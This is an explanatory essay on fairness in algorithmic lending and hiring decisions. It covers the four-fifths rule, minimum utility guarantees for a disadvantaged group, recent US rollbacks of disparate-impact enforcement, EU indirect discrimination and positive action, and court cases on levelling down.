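For the first step, federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb in their Uniform Guidelines of 1978. They generally treat a group's selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Smaller gaps can also count if they are statistically and practically significant, and larger gaps may not count if they are based on small numbers. The four-fifths guideline sets a relative minimum for B, which rises and falls with A's selection rate.

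The loan example can also describe an employer's hiring decisions, with success in the job in place of repayment. People who leave a job and then fail in the new one are worse off, like borrowers who default.

| Rule | Selection rate, A | Selection rate, B | B's rate as a share of A's | Utility of B | Employer's earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum of 0.20, lower threshold for B | 60% | 27.5% | 46% | 0.20 | 545 |
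| Minimum of 0.20, same rule for both | 65% | 27.5% | 42% | 0.20 | 535 |
| Four-fifths, lower threshold for B | 60% | 48% | 80% | 0.28 | 504 |
| Four-fifths, same rule for both | 88% | 71% | 80% | 0.28 | 143 |
| Very few hires | 20% | 16% | 80% | 0.14 | 252 |

Both ways of reaching the minimum fail the four-fifths comparison by a wide margin. The rule in the last row passes, but it gives B less than the employer's original rule did.

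The employer can reach the minimum without group thresholds by giving everyone with a 0.6 chance of success the same one in four chance of a job. It then loses 25 instead of 15, because it hires 50 people in A as well as 75 in B. Reaching the four-fifths ratio with one rule for both groups is much worse, because the employer must hire about 288 people who have a 0.3 chance of success and can expect to be worse off for being hired.

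An employer that fails the comparison can still justify the practice, and one that passes can still be held liable. In Connecticut v. Teal (1982), 54 per cent of Black candidates and 80 per cent of white candidates passed a written test for promotion. The state then promoted a larger share of Black candidates than of white candidates. The Supreme Court held that this final result was no defence against a claim by people the test had excluded, because Title VII protects individuals. A satisfactory average utility for B would be an even weaker defence, since Title VII contains no such standard.

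### Federal enforcement in late 2026

Federal agencies have largely stopped enforcing disparate impact. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* traces this to Executive Order 14281 of April 2025, which directed agencies to remove disparate impact from their guidance, regulations and enforcement. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed it from its rules for organisations that receive federal money. The Transportation Department did the same in June 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026), and the Education Department in July, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).

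In credit, the April 2026 rule also removed the "effects test", under which a neutral lending practice could be discriminatory because of its results. The bureau now says that ECOA does not recognise disparate impact. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the bureau had already told Congress it no longer used the concept in supervision or enforcement. The rule's effective date was 21 July 2026.

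Much of the underlying law remains in force. In 2015 the Supreme Court recognised disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) concludes that the change will matter most for credit cards, car finance and other loans outside the Act, and that it does not affect state laws. The federal housing department, HUD (2026), proposed in January to remove its own regulations on disparate-impact claims, but it cannot repeal the Act.

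The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) and three other organisations sued over the credit rule in May 2026, as Consumer Finance Monitor reports. They did not ask for a preliminary injunction, according to American Banker's *CFPB sued over new rule that would weaken fair-lending laws*. In September, NFHA (2026) welcomed guidance from fourteen state attorneys general, who said they would keep enforcing civil rights protections in lending, employment and other areas.

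Enforcement of employment law has changed more than the law itself. In an opinion of 9 June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's (EEOC) guidelines were unconstitutional because they pushed employers towards race-based decisions. The Office would presume that aptitude tests and background checks are job-related, and would impose liability only where a practice suggests a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination.

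The federal personnel office, OPM, then removed the Uniform Guidelines from its hiring regulations while keeping the requirement that selection methods be job-related. The EEOC sent its own repeal of the guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review reports that the commission's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. The four-fifths comparison may therefore soon lose its official status at the EEOC, though courts could still use it as a rough measure. Colvin (2026) reports in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance* that in October the commission also withdrew its 2012 guidance on applicants with criminal records.

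The opinion guides federal agencies but does not bind courts. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* summarises the response of former agency leaders, who object that the opinion relies heavily on a concurrence by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined. They also argue that the Supreme Court has long treated the bans on disparate treatment and disparate impact as compatible. Until a court decides otherwise, employees can still bring disparate-impact claims under Title VII.

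### Less discriminatory alternatives

In court, a minimum guarantee is most useful at the third step, where it can be proposed as the alternative the employer should have adopted. Its usefulness depends on whether that alternative may cost the employer anything. The Office of Legal Counsel requires it to be "equally effective", including in cost, and would defer to the employer if the cost is reasonably debatable. Under that standard, no alternative that gives B more utility would succeed against an employer who already earns the maximum of 560, because every such rule reduces the employer's earnings.

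The words "equally effective" come from case law, including Wards Cove v. Atonio, and are not in that part of the statute. The Supreme Court decided Wards Cove on 5 June 1989, and in 1991 Congress instructed courts to apply the concept of an alternative practice as the law stood on 4 June 1989. The office can reply that the passage in Wards Cove quotes a 1988 opinion, although only a plurality of justices joined that opinion. A court that allowed modest losses might accept a loss of 15 out of 560.

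Wilms and Heitz suggest using the utility-fairness frontier, the set of best possible trade-offs between earnings and fairness, to test whether a better alternative exists. Earlier searches compared the contested system only with a limited class of models, so failing to find a better alternative was weak evidence that none existed.

Suppose the employer has a cruder system that hires A's 600 best applicants but only 150 of B's 200 best, and mistakenly hires 50 people from B at 0.6. The employer earns 515, and B's utility is 0.148.

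| Alternative for the employer with the cruder system | Earnings | Utility of B |
|---|---|---|
| Rule in use | 515 | 0.148 |
| Better prediction, original threshold | 560 | 0.17 |
| Best for B at the same earnings, one rule for both groups | 515 | 0.224 |
| Best for B at the same earnings, group thresholds allowed | 515 | 0.26 |

The frontier calculated by Wilms and Heitz corresponds to the last row, because they include rules that depend on group membership. An American employer could not lawfully adopt the rule in that row. A rule on this frontier is good evidence for the defendant, since no alternative, lawful or not, beats it on both measures. A rule below the frontier is weaker evidence for the applicant, who should recalculate the frontier using only rules that the employer may lawfully adopt. In this case the employer would still lose the argument, because the second row improves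 both earnings and B's utility.

The frontier also depends on the information available. An employer could be on it only because nobody collected useful records about B, and better records would move the frontier. If the employer supplies the probability estimates, the applicant needs a chance to test them. A court interested in selection rates would also want a frontier for selection rates, since the best rule for B's utility may not be the best for B's selection rate.

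### Indirect discrimination and positive action in the European Union

Under EU law, direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic. Indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral rule puts a group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule passes the proportionality test, which requires it to pursue a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. The EU's directives on race and sex apply to services such as credit as well as to jobs.

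EU law has no four-fifths guideline. In Seymour-Smith (1999), 77.4 per cent of men and 68.9 per cent of women in the United Kingdom had worked long enough to qualify for protection against unfair dismissal. The Court of Justice said this gap did not appear large enough by itself to indicate sex discrimination, but added that a smaller gap could be enough if it persisted for a long time.

B could therefore reach its minimum and still be at a particular disadvantage. The level of the minimum matters more when the bank tries to justify the gap. With a minimum of 0.29, the bank can argue that it refuses only people whom a loan would probably harm. With a minimum of 0.20, it refuses 225 people in B who could expect to gain. It must then show that avoiding those losses is a legitimate aim and that no less harmful means would achieve it.

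The directives permit member states to adopt positive action, meaning measures that prevent or compensate for a group's disadvantages. The leading cases concern women's access to public jobs:

- In Kalanke (1995), the Court of Justice rejected automatic priority for women over equally qualified men.
- In Marschall (1997), it accepted a similar priority because the employer had to consider reasons specific to an individual man.
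- In Abrahamsson (2000), it rejected a Swedish rule that could favour a less qualified candidate from the under-represented sex.

When the lender has money for everyone, it approves people in B at 0.6 and refuses equally risky people in A, which resembles Kalanke. When it can make only 800 loans, it approves people in B at 0.6 instead of people in A at 0.9, which resembles Abrahamsson. Courts might treat credit differently from public jobs, but a lender that used group thresholds would take a serious legal risk, especially without a national law authorising those thresholds.

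The EU's AI Act does not set a minimum utility or a maximum gap in error rates. It classes many systems for credit scoring, hiring and school admissions as high-risk. Their developers must examine the data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, take steps to prevent and reduce them, and document accuracy for the groups the system is meant for. Developers may process sensitive data such as ethnicity, under safeguards, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. An amendment postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

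### When courts accept equal deprivation

Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that levelling down does not meet the substantive aims of equality law, but courts have accepted it several times as a way to end unequal treatment. In Palmer v. Thompson (1971), the US Supreme Court ruled five to four that Jackson, Mississippi, could close its public swimming pools instead of desegregating them. In Sessions v. Morales-Santana (2017), the Court reviewed a law that let unmarried American mothers pass citizenship to children born abroad after living in the United States for only a year, while unmarried fathers needed much longer. It found this unconstitutional and applied the longer period to both, because it thought Congress would have preferred that, so the man who brought the case gained nothing.

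European judges have often required temporary levelling up, in which the disadvantaged group receives the favoured group's terms. In Smith v Avdel (1994), an employer had raised women's pension age from 60 to 65 to match men's. The Court of Justice allowed the higher age for work done after the change, but required the employer to give men the women's terms for an earlier period of unequal treatment. Austria once gave members of four churches a paid holiday on Good Friday. In Cresco (2019), the Court held that other workers could claim the same benefit until the legislature restored equality. Austria then abolished the holiday for everyone.

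Courts have also rejected equal deprivation when it hid another inequality or harmed particular people because of race. Prince Edward County in Virginia closed its public schools to avoid integration while public money supported private schools for white children. The Supreme Court ruled against the county in 1964. In Ricci v. DeStefano (2009), New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better, so the successful candidates lost their chance of promotion and nobody else gained one. The Court held that this was disparate treatment, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would otherwise have been liable for disparate impact.

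These cases offer little legal support to a lender that equalises false negative rates by refusing about 35 of A's best applicants. Legislatures can withdraw a benefit from everyone, but the lender would still be making loans and would refuse those applicants because of their group.

### Reaching the minimum without group thresholds

A decision maker can often raise B's utility while applying the same rule to everyone. Suppose the lender asks all applicants for records of past rent payments. In B, the records divide the 300 people with a 0.6 chance of repaying into 100 with a 0.9 chance and 200 with a 0.45 chance. The lender keeps the same threshold and now approves the 100. This raises B's utility to 0.255 and adds 70 to earnings before the cost of the records, but B's approval rate is still only half of A's.

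Outreach can also raise the average. If 47 more people with a 0.9 chance applied from B, and the lender approved them all, B's utility would reach 0.20 and the lender would earn about 33 more. The new borrowers would benefit, but the people the lender had previously refused would still not get loans. A regulator who wanted to help those people should check their results separately.

More lending capacity helps when money is short, but the lender needs more of it if it must apply the same rule to both groups. To reach 0.20 for group B without taking loans from group A's best applicants, the lender needs 875 loans if it can favour B and 925 if it gives everyone at 0.6 the same chance.

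In the United States, even a neutral rule carries some legal risk if the decision maker adopts it to change the racial balance. The Office of Legal Counsel regards such a change as intentional discrimination against the group that loses by it. The point is far from settled, since the Office relies partly on Justice Alito's dissent from the Supreme Court's refusal in 2024 to hear a challenge to a Virginia school's admissions policy. A lender that collects rent records because they improve its forecasts has a business reason that does not depend on race. It would be harder to defend lowering the threshold for everyone at a loss, solely to raise B's numbers.
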